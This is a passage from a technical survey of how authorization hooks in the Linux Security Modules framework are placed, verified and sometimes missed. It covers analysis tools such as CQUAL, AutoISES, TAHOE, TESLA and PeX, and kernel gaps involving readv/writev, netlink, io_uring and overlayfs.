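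Faults of this kind are still a concern in Linux. In *Static Detection of TOCTOU Bugs Caused by Kernel Races*, Han, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied kernel patches and found that the most common root cause of the kernel's check-to-use gaps was a race, in which the result depends on the timing of concurrent operations. They built a static analysis tool, KERAT, to look for gaps caused by races.

Other errors in the category were much less clear. For instance, when a program changed a file's attributes, the hook received the directory entry, which is the kernel's record of the file's name. The kernel then took the inode from that entry and changed the inode. CQUAL reported an error because the check was on the directory entry and the operation was on the inode. Zhang and colleagues were unsure whether anyone could exploit this, since a user's program can't easily change which inode a directory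 entry leads to. They still disliked the pattern because it complicated the code and made races more likely.

Jaeger and colleagues were more confident, describing the link between the entry and its inode as fixed and counting these errors as harmless. CQUAL had flagged about 30 of some 250 variables in the kernel's general file-handling layer, and this pattern was one of the common reasons. If the link is fixed, a check on the entry also covers the inode, as they said. But whether it is fixed depends on the rest of the kernel, and CQUAL could not confirm it.

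### Reading a file through memory

Zhang and colleagues also found functions that used controlled objects without any check. Their main example involved files that a program maps into its own memory. The program can then read the file with ordinary memory instructions, without calling the kernel for each read. When it touches a part that is not yet in memory, the processor interrupts the program and the kernel fetches that part from the file. The kernel did not run a hook before this fetch.

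A program that had mapped a file into memory could keep reading it after an administrator changed the file's security settings to withdraw permission. If the program used the normal read call instead, a hook ran on every read, so the security module could apply the new settings and refuse access.

The LSM developers replied that checking each read was optional, and that modules would do it only for files that programs had not mapped. They did not add a hook to the other path, but they documented the limits of the read hook and the similar write hook so that people writing security modules would know about the inconsistency.

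This answer was defensible because checking every access to mapped memory would add far more overhead than checking every read call. But it departs from Saltzer's rule about current authority. Multics could apply that rule even to memory because its processor did the checking. On Linux, a policy that depends on withdrawing access promptly needs another way to handle existing mappings.

Mapping has its own hook, which runs when the program first asks for the mapping. A later fault involved a path that missed even this hook. The system call remap_file_pages changes which part of a file appears at a given place in a program's memory. In March 2019, Tong told kernel developers in *Repost* that this call did not run the mapping hook. The developers had answered an earlier message by explaining that the kernel would base the new permissions on those of the old mapping. Tong still thought the check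 was necessary, because the program might end up with a different file or region from the one the module had approved. Developers added the hook to the call in 2024, according to *CVE-2024-47745* (2024), in the US National Vulnerability Database.

### Operations that the kernel starts itself

The kernel performs some controlled operations without a request from a program. For example, when certain errors end a program, the kernel can save a copy of the program's memory in a "core" file for later study. A hook ran when the kernel created this file, but none ran when the kernel changed its position in the file or wrote the data. If a user's program had done the same work, hooks would have checked each of those steps.

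Another example was kswapd, a background task that frees memory when the system runs short. It may have to write inodes back to disk before releasing them, and it finds them through a global list of file systems. These operations did not go through the hooks that a system call would have.

Zhang and colleagues thought such operations were sensitive because the kernel's developers had put some limits of their own on them. But Zhang's team had not fully examined these paths and did not report an exploitable fault in any. It is also hard to say what a check should test when kswapd frees memory, because the only obvious subject is the kernel itself. The core file is a stronger case for a check, since its contents come from a particular user's program and someone may be able to influence where they go, although the check made when the file is created already provides much of the protection.

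### What the tool missed

The analysis also had false negatives, which are real faults that produce no warning. It covered only the twelve chosen types of record in four parts of the kernel, and it ignored global variables, which made up less than 2% of controlled objects. The handling of fields inside records was harder to allow for than these limits, because it could hide a missing check in code that the tool had apparently covered.

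Suppose a variable holds an inode that has passed a hook, so it is labelled checked. The code then assigns the same variable a different inode, taken from an unlabelled field in a directory entry. CQUAL gives unlabelled values whatever labels avoid a contradiction, so it can infer that the new inode is checked too. If the code passes that inode to a function that requires a check, CQUAL reports no error, although no hook has checked it.

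Zhang and colleagues knew they could avoid this by labelling every value taken from a field as unchecked, as they already did when the code passed a field straight to a function. They had not done so when they published, and said that these false negatives remained in their results. A similar problem arose where the code cast a value to a type such as an inode pointer, and for those casts they did write a script to add the missing label.

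Fields also caused false positives. When a hook had checked a directory entry and the code copied the entry's inode into a new variable, CQUAL treated that variable as unchecked because it could not infer that the check on the entry also covered the inode. Labelling the inode field as checked would not have solved this, because all directory entries shared one label for the field, including entries that no hook had examined. Zhang and colleagues wanted each record to have its own label, with rules for passing that label to the record's fields. CQUAL's developers had a temporary solution and were working on a general one.

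Zhang and colleagues wrote that they were able to "verify complete mediation" for important kernel structures. That is too strong for the results they had. A kernel that produced no warnings could still have contained an unchecked path through a field, and this kernel produced 126 even after the harmless functions had gone. What they did show is that a type checker can search the hooks in a real kernel within minutes, and can find a fault that ordinary testing would almost certainly miss. (PeX, a tool published in 2019, later took the search to the whole Linux kernel.)

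Fraser and colleagues also had trouble with unlabelled values, even with the newer version of CQUAL. In the MINIX code that sends signals to programs, a loop assigned an unlabelled value to a variable they had marked as unchecked. From that point CQUAL treated the variable as having no label, and accepted its use in a function that required a check. The researchers missed that call at first and found it only by reading the code. They called this behaviour "insecure by default", but accepted that there was a good reason for it, since programmers would otherwise have to label everything.

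Fraser and colleagues proposed a mode in which CQUAL would treat anything without a label as a potential problem. A forgotten label would then cause a false positive, which somebody would notice, instead of no warning. This applies Saltzer's rule about defaults to the tool that looks for missing checks. They left open whether people would tolerate the extra labelling.

Their study did find a check-to-use gap in the program that starts other programs on MINIX. The program checked whether a user was allowed to run a named file, then opened the file by name a second time with its own, greater privileges. Nobody could exploit this yet because MINIX 3.1.1 lacked symbolic links, which let one name redirect to another file, but its developers planned to add them in the next release. The researchers noticed the fault while reading the code to decide where the labels should go, and CQUAL did not report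 it.

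## Working out which checks are required

CQUAL could report a missing check in Linux only because Zhang and colleagues had specified where checks were required. They took their list of required permissions from an earlier study, in which the same group had logged a running kernel and inferred the requirements from the checks it made.

### Operations whose checks vary

In that study, Edwards and colleagues assumed that the LSM developers had placed most hooks correctly. If so, the checks that normally run before an operation are probably the ones it needs, and an operation that sometimes runs with fewer checks is worth examining. They tested this approach on Linux 2.4.16 with the LSM patch of 10 December 2001.

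The researchers built the kernel with a modified GCC that inserted a logging call before each controlled operation. Each entry identified the object, the field and whether the kernel read or wrote it. A security module logged every check, and breakpoints marked where each system call began and ended, so the researchers could match checks to operations within one call. This slowed a benchmark by just over 10%. Full logs would have grown faster than the disk could store them, so the researchers recorded only one system call in 20.

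Write A(c) for the set of checks that have passed on an object when the kernel performs a controlled operation c on it. Edwards and colleagues treated two kinds of variation as always suspicious:

- If c₁ and c₂ are the same operation at the same place in the code, in system calls with the same name and relevant arguments, then A(c₁) should equal A(c₂). The route the kernel took to get there should make no difference.
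- If c₁ and c₂ are at different places in one function but access the same field in the same way, A(c₁) should again equal A(c₂).

Other variation can be legitimate. For example, opening a file for writing needs a different check from opening it for reading. So the tool first tests whether all the controlled operations in a system call have the same checks. If they don't, it splits them by the call's arguments, then by type of record, individual object, field and function, until every operation in a group has the same checks. A person then has to read the groups and decide whether those checks are correct.

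In the read system call, nearly every operation on a file or its inode came after a check for read permission. The exception was an unchecked operation on the inode of the file's directory, which the kernel used to determine whether to notify another program about the read. Edwards and colleagues decided this was harmless because the kernel sends the notification only if it has allowed the read.

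The method also found real faults, including one in setgroups16, which sets the list of groups that a program belongs to. Linux kept this call for older programs that used 16-bit numbers for users and groups. Most such calls convert the numbers to 32 bits and pass them to the current version of the call, which contains the hook. But setgroups16 handles a whole array of numbers, and it did the work itself, without the hook, because that was easier than converting the array. The standard C library no longer offered the call, so the researchers had to write an assembly-language program to exploit the fault.

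Three more faults concerned the settings that tell the kernel which program to signal about input and output on a file, and which signal to send. A program could change the recipient, called the file's owner, through the system call fcntl. It could also clear the owner by giving up a lease, an arrangement in which the kernel warns a program before another one opens the file. The two requests changed the same field after different checks:

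| Request to fcntl | Effect on the owner field | Checks that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Set the owner | Changes it to the given program | General fcntl check and owner check |
| Give up a lease | Resets it to zero | General fcntl check only |

A program could also make itself the owner of a virtual network device without the owner check, or change which signal the kernel would send. Developers patched all four faults but not the other anomaly on the researchers' list, the unchecked read of a mapped file.

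A tool that only checked whether some hook had run would have accepted the lease request. Jaeger and colleagues noticed the problem while writing a filter, a rule that selects the log entries whose checks should match. They expected that specialists would have to write these filters, because they require deep knowledge of the kernel and its hooks. They still found more problems this way than with CQUAL, because each filter let them concentrate on a small set of operations.

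Edwards and colleagues exercised the kernel with LMBench (a set of performance benchmarks), a vulnerability scanner, a kernel build, some ordinary use and programs they wrote to follow up suspicions. LMBench alone runs only about 20% of the kernel's code. They had analysed only the file system in detail and had begun analysing running programs, although they had also instrumented the networking records.

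The tool can also miss a fault when an operation never has a check, because there is no inconsistency to report. A reviewer might question the operation after seeing it in a group with no checks, but many harmless operations are in such groups too.

Jaeger and colleagues wanted to make up for the limited coverage by using CQUAL to search the paths that no test had run. They left line numbers out of the runtime output to make the results easier to compare between kernel versions. Jaeger, Edwards and Zhang published a journal version of the work in 2004, *Consistency analysis of authorization hook placement in the Linux security modules framework*.

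### Placing the hooks automatically

If a program can work out which checks an operation needs, it might also place the hooks. *Automatic Placement of Authorization Hooks in the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Ganapathy, Jaeger and Jha, 2005) presents TAHOE, a tool that takes a kernel without hooks and the source code of a security module, and works out where the kernel should call the module's functions.

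TAHOE connects the two through a list of 504 security-sensitive operations, such as writing to a file or searching a directory. Ganapathy and colleagues took the list from existing security modules, including the one for Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux).

TAHOE first analyses each hook function to find which operations it authorises and under what conditions. One SELinux function, for instance, checks for permission to search a directory or to write to it, depending on an argument. TAHOE records each operation with the argument that triggers its check, because the kernel must pass that argument when it calls the hook to authorise the operation.

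It then has to recognise the same operations in the kernel, where removing a directory is just a series of changes to records. Ganapathy and colleagues wrote rules, which they called idioms, to describe the changes that give each operation away. In simplified form, two of them are:

```
remove a directory:  set an inode's size to 0
                     AND lower an inode's link count

unlink a file:       lower an inode's link count
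                     AND NOT set an inode's size to 0
```

An inode's link count is the number of names that refer to it. The changes can be in different functions, since kernel functions often call helpers to do part of their work. TAHOE therefore collects the changes from each function and everything it calls before applying the idioms.

Finally, the tool looks for a set of hooks that covers all the operations a kernel function performs. For the function that removes a directory in the ext2 file system, the match is:

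| Operation performed | Hook that authorises it |
|---|---|
| Remove a directory | Directory-removal hook |
| Search the parent directory | Directory-removal hook |
| Write to the parent directory | General permission hook, called with the argument for writing |

Finding the smallest such set can take impractically long in general, but only a few hooks are candidates for any one function. TAHOE chooses among them with a simple heuristic based on how many operations each hook shares with the function. It then places the hooks before calls to the deepest function in the chain that still performs the whole operation, so that the check is close to the operation.

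Ganapathy and colleagues tested TAHOE on Linux 2.4.21 by comparing its output with the SELinux hooks that developers had placed by hand. SELinux had 149 hooks at 248 locations, and the test covered 38 of those hooks:

| | Locations in SELinux | Locations where TAHOE added an extra hook | Hooks TAHOE missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hooks (26) | 40 | 13 | 4 |
| Socket hooks (12) | 12 | 4 | 0 |

One of the four misses occurred because nobody had written idioms for operations on a file that one program passes to another. The other three involved the hook for setting a file's owner, which was also the missing check in the lease fault. In SELinux this hook only updated the module's own data, so TAHOE classified it as authorising nothing. TAHOE left out a fifth hook for a similar reason, but correctly, because that hook's SELinux function always gave permission.

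The extra hooks came from idioms that were too loose. These hooks don't leave any path unchecked, but they can deny access to people who have all the permissions they actually need. A developer would therefore have had to remove a hook or refine an idiom at about a third of the locations.

The researchers wrote about 100 idioms in a week, not much work for a kernel this size, and hoped most would carry over to later versions. They still had to work out by hand which objects to pass to each hook and which arguments to use. TAHOE could place a hook only before a function call, but SELinux sometimes needs one before a single change to a record.

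Agreement with SELinux is also a limited test of TAHOE. Ganapathy and colleagues believed that the manual hook placement was free of bugs because other researchers had examined it thoroughly. But TAHOE's list of operations came partly from SELinux, so the two could easily share an omission. If the designers of the security modules never thought of an operation, it is not on the list, and TAHOE will not place a hook for it.

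### Learning the rule from most of the code

By 2008, nobody had adopted automatic placement in practice, according to Tan, Zhang and colleagues, in *AutoISES*. Xiaolan Zhang, the first author of the CQUAL study, was one of the team. They criticised that study's rule as too broad, because most uses of a file's record are not reads or writes of the file. Their tool, AutoISES, infers narrower rules from the code itself. (PeX, the 2019 tool, also infers which functions need a check.)

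AutoISES starts with a list of the hook functions, which is fairly easy to get. For each hook, it finds the places that call it and collects the fields and global variables that the code uses afterwards. It keeps only the uses that these places have in common. Functions that read and write files go by many names, but Tan and colleagues found that they shared 22 such uses, including reading the file's flags and the inode's size. The tool defines reading or writing a file as those 22 uses together, and its rule is that the file-permission hook must run before them.

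Some hooks are called from only one or two places in the kernel, which gives AutoISES little to compare. The hook for removing a directory is called from one place, but that call protects the separate removal functions of many file systems. AutoISES treats each of those functions as another example.

The tool then searches for code that performs an operation without its hook. By default, it reports a place in Linux where more than half of the rule's uses are unprotected. It classes the report as an error if a program outside the kernel can reach the operation through a system call, and as a warning otherwise.

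Tan and colleagues ran AutoISES on Linux and on Xen, which lets several operating systems share one computer. The tool inferred 84 rules and reported eight errors and 293 warnings. Six of the errors were real violations. The researchers examined only the 28 highest-ranked warnings and found two more violations, so the number among the other 265 is unknown. Developers confirmed seven of these eight violations.

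Five of the eight were exploitable. In Linux 2.6.21.5, for example, the splice operations, which move data between a file and a pipe (a channel between programs), did not call the file-permission hook. The other three were inconsistencies that might not be exploitable. In one, code that received network messages skipped the hook and called the underlying policy function directly. The check still took place, but a security module that put a different policy behind the hook could not have enforced it there.

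One of the two false positives raised the same question as mapped files. Linux lets a program submit a read or write and collect the result with a later system call. The kernel checks permission when the program submits the request, and AutoISES reported that the later call had no check. If someone withdraws permission between the two calls, the kernel can still carry out the operation. The developers acknowledged this but were unlikely to change it. Tan and colleagues counted the report as a false positive, although it was a real gap under Saltzer's rule about current authority.

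The method depends on most of the code being right. Suppose ten functions perform the same operation and nine of them call the proper hook. The tool can infer a rule from what the nine share and report the tenth. If only one function calls the hook, the tool has nothing to compare it with, so the rule will include whatever else that function does. The nine faulty functions may then differ too much from the rule for the tool to report them. If none calls the hook, the tool can't infer a rule that requires it.

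The result would be worse if developers had copied the wrong hook into eight of the ten functions. AutoISES would infer that the wrong hook was required, accept those eight functions and report the two correct ones as violations.

The assumption was reasonable for Linux, where developers and researchers had been correcting the hooks for years, but it is weaker for new code. Linux 2.6.11 contained a hook for classifying network traffic that no part of the kernel yet called, so AutoISES could not learn when to use it. Tan and colleagues also suspected that Xen's hooks had too few calls to give precise rules. They raised the reporting threshold for Xen from 50% to 90% to reduce noise.

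AutoISES also does not test whether the hook checked the same object that the code later used, so it would have missed the file-lock fault that CQUAL found. It ignores which branch of an "if" statement contains a check, so it can also miss a path that skips the check.

### Writing down what should have happened

Programmers often know that a check should have run by the time the kernel reaches a certain line. In FreeBSD, another operating system, a program can query whether a network socket is ready for use. The kernel checks permission near the start of this request, then calls through several function pointers before it reaches the code that inspects the socket. Function pointers can lead to different functions at different times, so it is hard to prove from the code that every route to the inspection includes the check.

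An ordinary assertion, which is a test that programmers put in their code to catch mistakes, can only examine values at that moment. Anderson, Watson and colleagues (2014), in *TESLA*, let programmers make assertions about earlier events as well. For the socket, they wrote:

```c
TESLA_SYSCALL_PREVIOUSLY(
    mac_socket_check_poll(active_cred, so) == 0);
```

Here "so" is the socket, "active_cred" is the identity the current program is running under, and 0 means the check allowed the request. The assertion therefore requires that the kernel checked this identity's access to this socket, and allowed it, earlier in the same system call.

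TESLA turns each assertion into a small state machine and adds code to the kernel to drive it. When a check succeeds, TESLA records which socket it covered. When the kernel reaches the assertion, TESLA looks for a record for the current socket and reports an error if there is none. It clears the records when the system call ends, so a check made during one system call cannot satisfy an assertion in the next.

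Anderson and colleagues added 84 assertions to FreeBSD. Of these, 47 were about its access-control framework, which uses hooks much as LSM does, and 37 were about what one process (a running program) may do to another. The researchers found that the kernel ran the socket check when a program used the system calls select or poll, but not when it used kqueue to request the same information.

They also found a check that used the wrong identity. On one route, the kernel passed the check the identity stored when a program first opened the file or socket, instead of the identity of the program making the request. If a program with more privileges had opened the socket, the check could allow something the current program had no right to do. AutoISES would probably have missed this, since the right hook did run.

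Writing the assertions took about four hours. Debugging them, along with TESLA and the kernel, took another two days, even though the researchers had worked on these parts of FreeBSD themselves. For instance, the kernel uses different hooks when it opens a file to run it as a program or to load it as a kernel module. The researchers had thought one hook authorised every opening of a file, so they had to rewrite the assertion to accept any of the three.

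That revision made the assertion less strict. It now passes if the kernel runs the hook for loading a module when it should have run the one for opening a file. A stricter version would need information about why the kernel was opening the file.

Like Edwards and colleagues' tool, TESLA checks only the code that runs, but it can show which assertions the tests never reached. FreeBSD's test suite for access control between processes missed 26 of the 37 assertions on that subject. Nineteen of the 26 were in an old facility that FreeBSD disables by default, but the other seven were in facilities for scheduling programs and assigning them to processors.

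After the researchers optimised TESLA, compiling a large program on the instrumented kernel took less than 10% longer, though some tests that did little except make system calls took up to seven times as long. With 85 assertions, rebuilding the kernel after a small change took 37 times as long as usual, because an assertion in one file can refer to events in any other.

AutoISES, a static tool, analysed about five million lines of Linux in under three and a half hours. The University of Cambridge's *TESLA* project page therefore overstates a motive for the project when it says that existing tools were mostly static and could not work effectively on very large C programs. But static tools do have trouble following function pointers and particular objects through a kernel, and TESLA avoids both problems by observing the kernel as it runs.

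### What each method takes on trust

An operation with no check anywhere is a hard case for all of these tools, as is a check on the wrong object:

| Tool | What it relies on | If an operation has no check anywhere | If the check is on the wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and colleagues' runtime tool | Tests that run the relevant code, and hooks that are mostly right | No anomaly, though a reviewer may notice the empty group | Can show up if the two objects differ during a test |
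| TAHOE | A list of operations and hand-written idioms | Places a hook if the operation is on the list and a hook covers it | A person chooses the object |
| AutoISES | Code that is mostly right | No rule, so no warning | No warning |
| TESLA | Correct assertions, and tests that reach them | An error only if someone wrote an assertion | An error if the two objects differ during a test |

TAHOE is the most promising for an operation that nobody has checked, because its idioms describe what the kernel does and don't depend on where the existing hooks are. It is therefore more useful for a new system than for Linux, where most hooks were already in place and the more likely fault was a single forgotten path. AutoISES is good at finding such a path and needs the least preparation. With TESLA, someone has to think about each operation, but it can then test the object and the identity as well as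 the hook.

None of these tools can determine how long a check should remain valid, which was the open question with mapped files and with requests that finish in a later system call. With TESLA, the programmer must choose a time limit when writing the assertion. If the limit is a single system call, a read submitted in one call and completed in another will cause an error, and somebody must then decide whether to change the kernel or the assertion.

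## Three later Linux gaps: rewritten code, batched messages and a new interface

CQUAL, AutoISES and the other tools each examine one version of a kernel. Linux developers release a new version every two or three months, and any of their changes can remove a hook or add a path without one. In October 2002 the LSM developers agreed to drop the lseek hook because it protected very little. At about the same time, two other system calls lost their hook by accident.

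### A hook lost in a rewrite

The read system call copies data from a file into one area of a program's memory. The readv call fills several areas in a single request, so a program can put a record's header in one place and its contents in another. The write and writev calls copy data from memory to a file in the same two ways. All four calls need the file-permission hook because they move data into or out of a file.

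The original LSM code had a hook on both readv and writev, according to *Complete coverage in Linux security modules*, an article on the Linux news site LWN. Programmers rewrote the two calls in late 2002, around development version 2.5.47, and left out the hook calls. Nearly three years later Kostik Belousov noticed and filed a bug with Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux. Belousov (2005), in *[PATCH] readv/writev syscalls are not checked by lsm*, restored the check with a patch dated 28 September. Chris Wright, the first author of the 2002 LSM paper, accepted it the next day.

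LWN thought the gap had minimal practical effect, because any decent security module checks permission when a program opens the file. As with mapped files, the gap mattered mainly if someone withdrew permission while the file was open.

LWN was more concerned about how easily this had happened. Most kernel developers knew little about LSM, the rules for placing hooks were poorly documented, and code without a hook worked fine in normal use. LWN suggested an automated audit, perhaps using sparse, a tool already used to check kernel code. Jaeger and colleagues had earlier suggested running CQUAL with every build, which would probably have flagged the rewritten functions.

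Two weeks after the first patch, Wright (2005), in *LSM update, another missing hook*, passed on a second one from Belousov. This gap was in asynchronous input and output, where a program submits a read or write and collects the result later. The patch added a check at submission, which Belousov thought was enough. (AutoISES later questioned this arrangement.)

The repair to readv and writev was also incomplete. A 64-bit kernel can run older 32-bit programs, but their requests have a different layout, so the kernel has separate "compat" functions for them. The compat code for readv and writev needed its own call to the hook, which Belousov's patch had not added. Al Viro, another kernel developer, spotted the omission, and Morris (2006), in *[PATCH] LSM* posted a fix on 26 April 2006.

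Tsirkin (2005), in *[PATCH 1/5] compat_ioctl call seems to miss a security hook*, had already found the same omission in January 2005 in the compat (32-bit) version of ioctl, a system call that sends commands to devices. One comment in the patch is a question about how a security module is supposed to detect that the request came from a 32-bit program. The kernel now has a separate hook for such requests.

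Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4 customers were still running the old code. Baron (2006), in *CVE-2006-1856 LSM missing readv/writev*, reported on 12 May that it lacked the hook on both the readv and writev paths, and attached a patch for them. Red Hat released an updated kernel on 24 May. Ubuntu's *CVE-2006-1856* (2006) rates the flaw medium priority, says it might let attackers bypass access restrictions, and lists a security notice of 15 June. Neither Baron nor Ubuntu mentions an actual attack.

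### One decision for several messages

In CVE-2020-10751, the kernel called the hook in the right place, but the SELinux function behind it was faulty. Programs use netlink to exchange messages with the kernel, for example to read or change network settings. Each message starts with a header that gives its length and type, and one buffer can hold several messages. The kernel passes the whole buffer to the hook before delivering it.

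SELinux read the type of the first message in the buffer, looked up the permission that type required and checked whether the program had it. It then applied that decision to any other messages in the buffer, even if they required a different permission. NVD's *CVE-2020-10751* attributes this to an incorrect assumption that a buffer would contain only one message.

Dmitry Vyukov of Google reported the fault. Paul Moore, who maintains both SELinux and the LSM framework, repaired it in *selinux*. His fix makes SELinux check each message in the buffer in turn and stop at the first refusal. According to NVD, the flaw affected kernels before Linux 5.7, which came out in 2020.

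Red Hat's *CVE-2020-10751* says there was "no known ability for an attacker to abuse this flaw". Red Hat still scored it 6.1 out of 10 and rated the possible loss of confidentiality as high. The score reflects the harm that could follow if someone found a way to use the flaw.

A search for missing hooks would not have found this fault, because the hook did run on the buffer. CQUAL would have treated the buffer as checked, and AutoISES would have found the expected hook. TESLA could have caught the fault only if a programmer had thought to write an assertion about each message.

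To check every message, SELinux has to work out where each one ends, but some netlink code doesn't set the length field reliably, so Moore couldn't reject every buffer with a bad length. Instead, SELinux stops at the first invalid length, as the kernel's standard function for receiving netlink messages does. This avoids the problem in VM/370, where the check and the channel interpreted the same commands differently. But the two functions must keep handling lengths the same way, and they are in different parts of the kernel, so a programmer who changes one may not think to change the other.

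### A second way to ask the kernel for work

Each system call takes time because the processor has to switch into the kernel and back. Linux 5.1, released in May 2019, introduced an interface called io_uring to reduce this overhead. The program adds requests, such as reading a file or sending data, to a queue in memory that it shares with the kernel. The kernel carries them out and puts the results in a second queue. One system call can submit many requests, and in one mode a kernel thread checks the queue so that the program doesn't have to make a call for each batch. LWN's *Task-level io_uring restrictions* describes io_uring as, for practical purposes, an independent system-call interface.

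LSM's hooks are deep in the kernel, in functions that io_uring also uses, so ordinary reads and writes could still reach a hook. Mechanisms tied to the system call itself worked less well. LWN gives the example of seccomp, which restricts the system calls a program can make. Seccomp doesn't work with io_uring's operations, so applications that rely on it disable io_uring altogether.

The kernel's audit system, which records what users do, was also built around system calls. Phoronix's *SELinux/LSM/Smack Controls + Auditing For IO_uring Comes With Linux 5.16* quotes the SELinux developers as saying that audit lacked the information needed to record io_uring operations properly, and that hooks were missing for some of io_uring's more unusual features.

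Moore (2021), in *[RFC PATCH 7/9] lsm,io_uring*, proposed the first two hooks on 21 May 2021, two years after io_uring's release. One lets a security module refuse a request to run under a stored identity other than the program's own. The other controls whether a program may start the kernel thread that watches the queue.

Audit caused more argument than the hooks. Pavel Begunkov, an io_uring developer, objected that the proposed code would add about eight instructions to every operation, even on machines where the administrator had turned audit off. Most Linux distributions build their kernels with audit included, so most users would be affected. Even this small addition matters because io_uring exists to keep the overhead of each operation low.

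In *Re*, his 26 May reply to Begunkov, Moore (2021) wrote that governments, hospitals and banks could not use Linux without audit. He said that leaving io_uring out of audit would create a "very serious blind spot" in the record of what a user did. He feared that if the two groups couldn't agree, he would have to make people choose between audit and io_uring when they built a kernel, which he thought would be awful.

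Moore thought that most operations were relevant to security, and that auditing only the important ones, though faster, would make it easier to forget new ones. Jens Axboe, who maintains io_uring, suggested auditing every operation unless its entry in a central table opted out. If a programmer adds an operation without thinking about audit, the kernel then audits it anyway. This is close to Saltzer's rule about defaults, since forgetting makes the operation slightly slower instead of leaving it out of the log.

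Moore adopted the suggestion, but Linus Torvalds initially refused to merge the work because he saw no sign that anyone had discussed it with the io_uring developers. In *Re*, his reply on 1 November, Moore (2021) listed four rounds of patches since May. The io_uring developers had commented on the first round but not on the later ones, despite explicit requests for review. The changes went into Linux 5.16, which came out in January 2022, more than two and a half years after io_uring itself.

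### The command operation

Within months, io_uring had another operation without a hook. This operation lets a program pass a command directly to a device driver or another part of the kernel, and only the recipient can interpret the command. LSM developers had raised concerns about the operation early in 2022, but it still had no hook in July, in the sixth test version of Linux 5.19.

Luis Chamberlain posted a patch to add the missing security hook on 13 July (Chamberlain, 2022, *lsm,io_uring*). Moore at first directed his frustration at Chamberlain, who hadn't written the new operation, but later apologised. Moore still complained that security modules were "routinely left out of the discussion" when developers added features. He had been willing to treat the first io_uring omission as an honest oversight, but he wrote that this one looked to him like an effort to avoid the LSM developers.

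Axboe denied any ill intent and said that people just don't think to add hooks. He didn't use the security modules, had little idea what they did and knew nobody outside their development who used them. For him, they mostly added overhead and maintenance work. He agreed that the original patches should have included the hook and promised to watch for this in future.

Axboe also recalled that nobody had mentioned the missing hook when developers discussed the operation at a conference that year. Chamberlain (2022), in *[PATCH] lsm,io_uring* replied that he had raised it there as a priority with the developer leading the work, but that such tasks get "punted for 'eventually'". Axboe's explanation seems more likely than deliberate avoidance, and Chamberlain's account supports it. The problem Axboe describes is also harder to fix, because a programmer who never thinks about hooks won't know there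 is anybody to consult.

The new hook added a check to the path, but a security module can't easily tell what a program is requesting, because the same command number can mean different things to different devices. Moore expected modules to allow either all of a device's commands or none. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, the hook provided complete mediation of these commands without complete authorization. Casey Schaufler, who maintains a security module called Smack, objected that every module would now need to know the details of every part of the kernel that accepted commands.

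The older ioctl call has much the same problem. In an LWN reader discussion, *Security requirements for new kernel features*, khuey (2022) asked why the new operation was any worse. Schaufler answered that neither SELinux nor Smack had a satisfactory way to handle ioctl, so developers had had a chance to learn from it.

Moore and Axboe agreed not to rush the hook into 5.19 about a week before its release. Moore (2022), in *[PATCH 0/3] LSM hooks for IORING_OP_URING_CMD*, posted the hook with support for SELinux and Smack on 22 August. It went out for review in September as an update to kernels already in use. Users of the first 5.19 release therefore had the operation without the hook.

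In January 2025 Hamza Mahfooz proposed a simpler control, a hook that decides whether a program may use io_uring at all. Schaufler (2025), in *Re*, disliked it because it looked like a way for io_uring's developers to avoid responsibility for working properly with security modules. Moore disagreed. An all-or-nothing hook is crude, but it gives administrators some control while finer checks are missing. It may also reduce the pressure to write those checks, as Schaufler feared.

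### Why hooks fall behind the kernel

Linux developers try hard not to change how system calls behave, because existing programs depend on them and users complain when something breaks. LSM hooks lack this protection because they are internal to the kernel. In *New LSM hooks*, Moore (2019) answered Schaufler's complaint that developers sometimes sped up a feature in a way that bypassed the usual hooks, and that LSM maintainers often heard about new hooks only afterwards. Moore saw an advantage in developers being able to change the hooks whenever necessary. Other groups had done so without much notice, and he thought it had generally worked out.

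This freedom makes a missing hook easy to add once somebody notices it, but it also lets a programmer delete an existing one, as happened with readv, without breaking any application. The people who change a path often don't need its check themselves, and their own tests don't reveal that the check is gone. So a full audit of the hooks in one release doesn't establish that the next release's hooks are complete.

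Developers can add security hooks while a new interface is still under review. In 2025 Andrey Albershteyn was working on new system calls for reading and setting extra file attributes. The patches, including *[PATCH v6 2/6] lsm* (2025), contained a hook for each operation, and Moore (2025), in *[PATCH v5 2/7] lsm*, had reviewed an earlier version in May, before programs could use the calls.

In 2026, Moore set out to repair a gap in an older part of the kernel, the overlayfs file system. Overlayfs stacks directories on top of one another and presents them as one, and container software often uses it to share files. A file in overlayfs has two records in the kernel, one for the file the program sees and another for the "backing file" that holds the data. Moore (2026), in *[PATCH 0/3] Fix incorrect overlayfs mmap() and mprotect() LSM access controls*, explained that the checks on mapped memory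 did not cover both records.

When a program maps such a file, the existing hook checks the file that the program sees. The kernel then attaches the mapping to the backing file, which had no check of its own. If the program later asks to change its access to that memory, for example to make it writable, the kernel can find only the backing file from the mapping. The module therefore could not identify the file it had approved.

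Moore (2026), in *[PATCH v4 2/3] lsm*, added a hook for mapping the backing file and a place where security modules can store information about the visible file when the kernel opens the backing file. The patch avoids a simpler direct link between the two files' records because each record would then have kept the other in use, and the kernel could never have discarded either. With these changes, SELinux can require that the program has rights to the visible file and that whoever set up the overlay has rights to the backing file.

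The repair also has to reach older kernels that people still run. *[PATCH OLK-6.6 0/4] Fix CVE-2026-46054* adapts it for version 6.6 of the kernel in openEuler, a Linux distribution. Cai (2026), in *[stable/linux-6.12.y 0/2] Backport*, adapted it for Linux 6.12 in June, more than two months after Moore's April patch. Cai reported that the result passed 135 overlay tests from SELinux's test suite.

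## PeX, 2019: searching the whole Linux kernel for missing checks

Developers came across the gaps in readv, netlink and io_uring one at a time. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *PeX*, presented a static analysis tool that searches the whole kernel at once. They ran it on Linux 4.18.5, which comes to 15.8 million lines of code with almost every option switched on. (Tong Zhang, the first author, is not the Xiaolan Zhang who led the CQUAL study.)

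PeX covers ordinary file permissions and capabilities as well as LSM hooks. Capabilities divide the superuser's powers into 38 separate privileges, so that a program can have one without the rest. Like AutoISES, PeX infers from existing code which operations need a check. It then follows every path from a system call to such an operation and reports those that lack the check. This requires an accurate map of which functions call which, and such a map is hard to build for the kernel.

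### Calls through stored pointers

A C program can store the address of a function in a record and call the function later without naming it. This is an indirect call. Linux uses indirect calls to give very different pieces of code a common interface. Each file system, for example, fills in a record called file_operations with its own functions:

| Slot in the record | ext4 (local disks) | NFS (files on a network) |
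|---|---|---|
| read_iter | ext4_file_read_iter | nfs_file_read |
| write_iter | ext4_file_write_iter | nfs_file_write |

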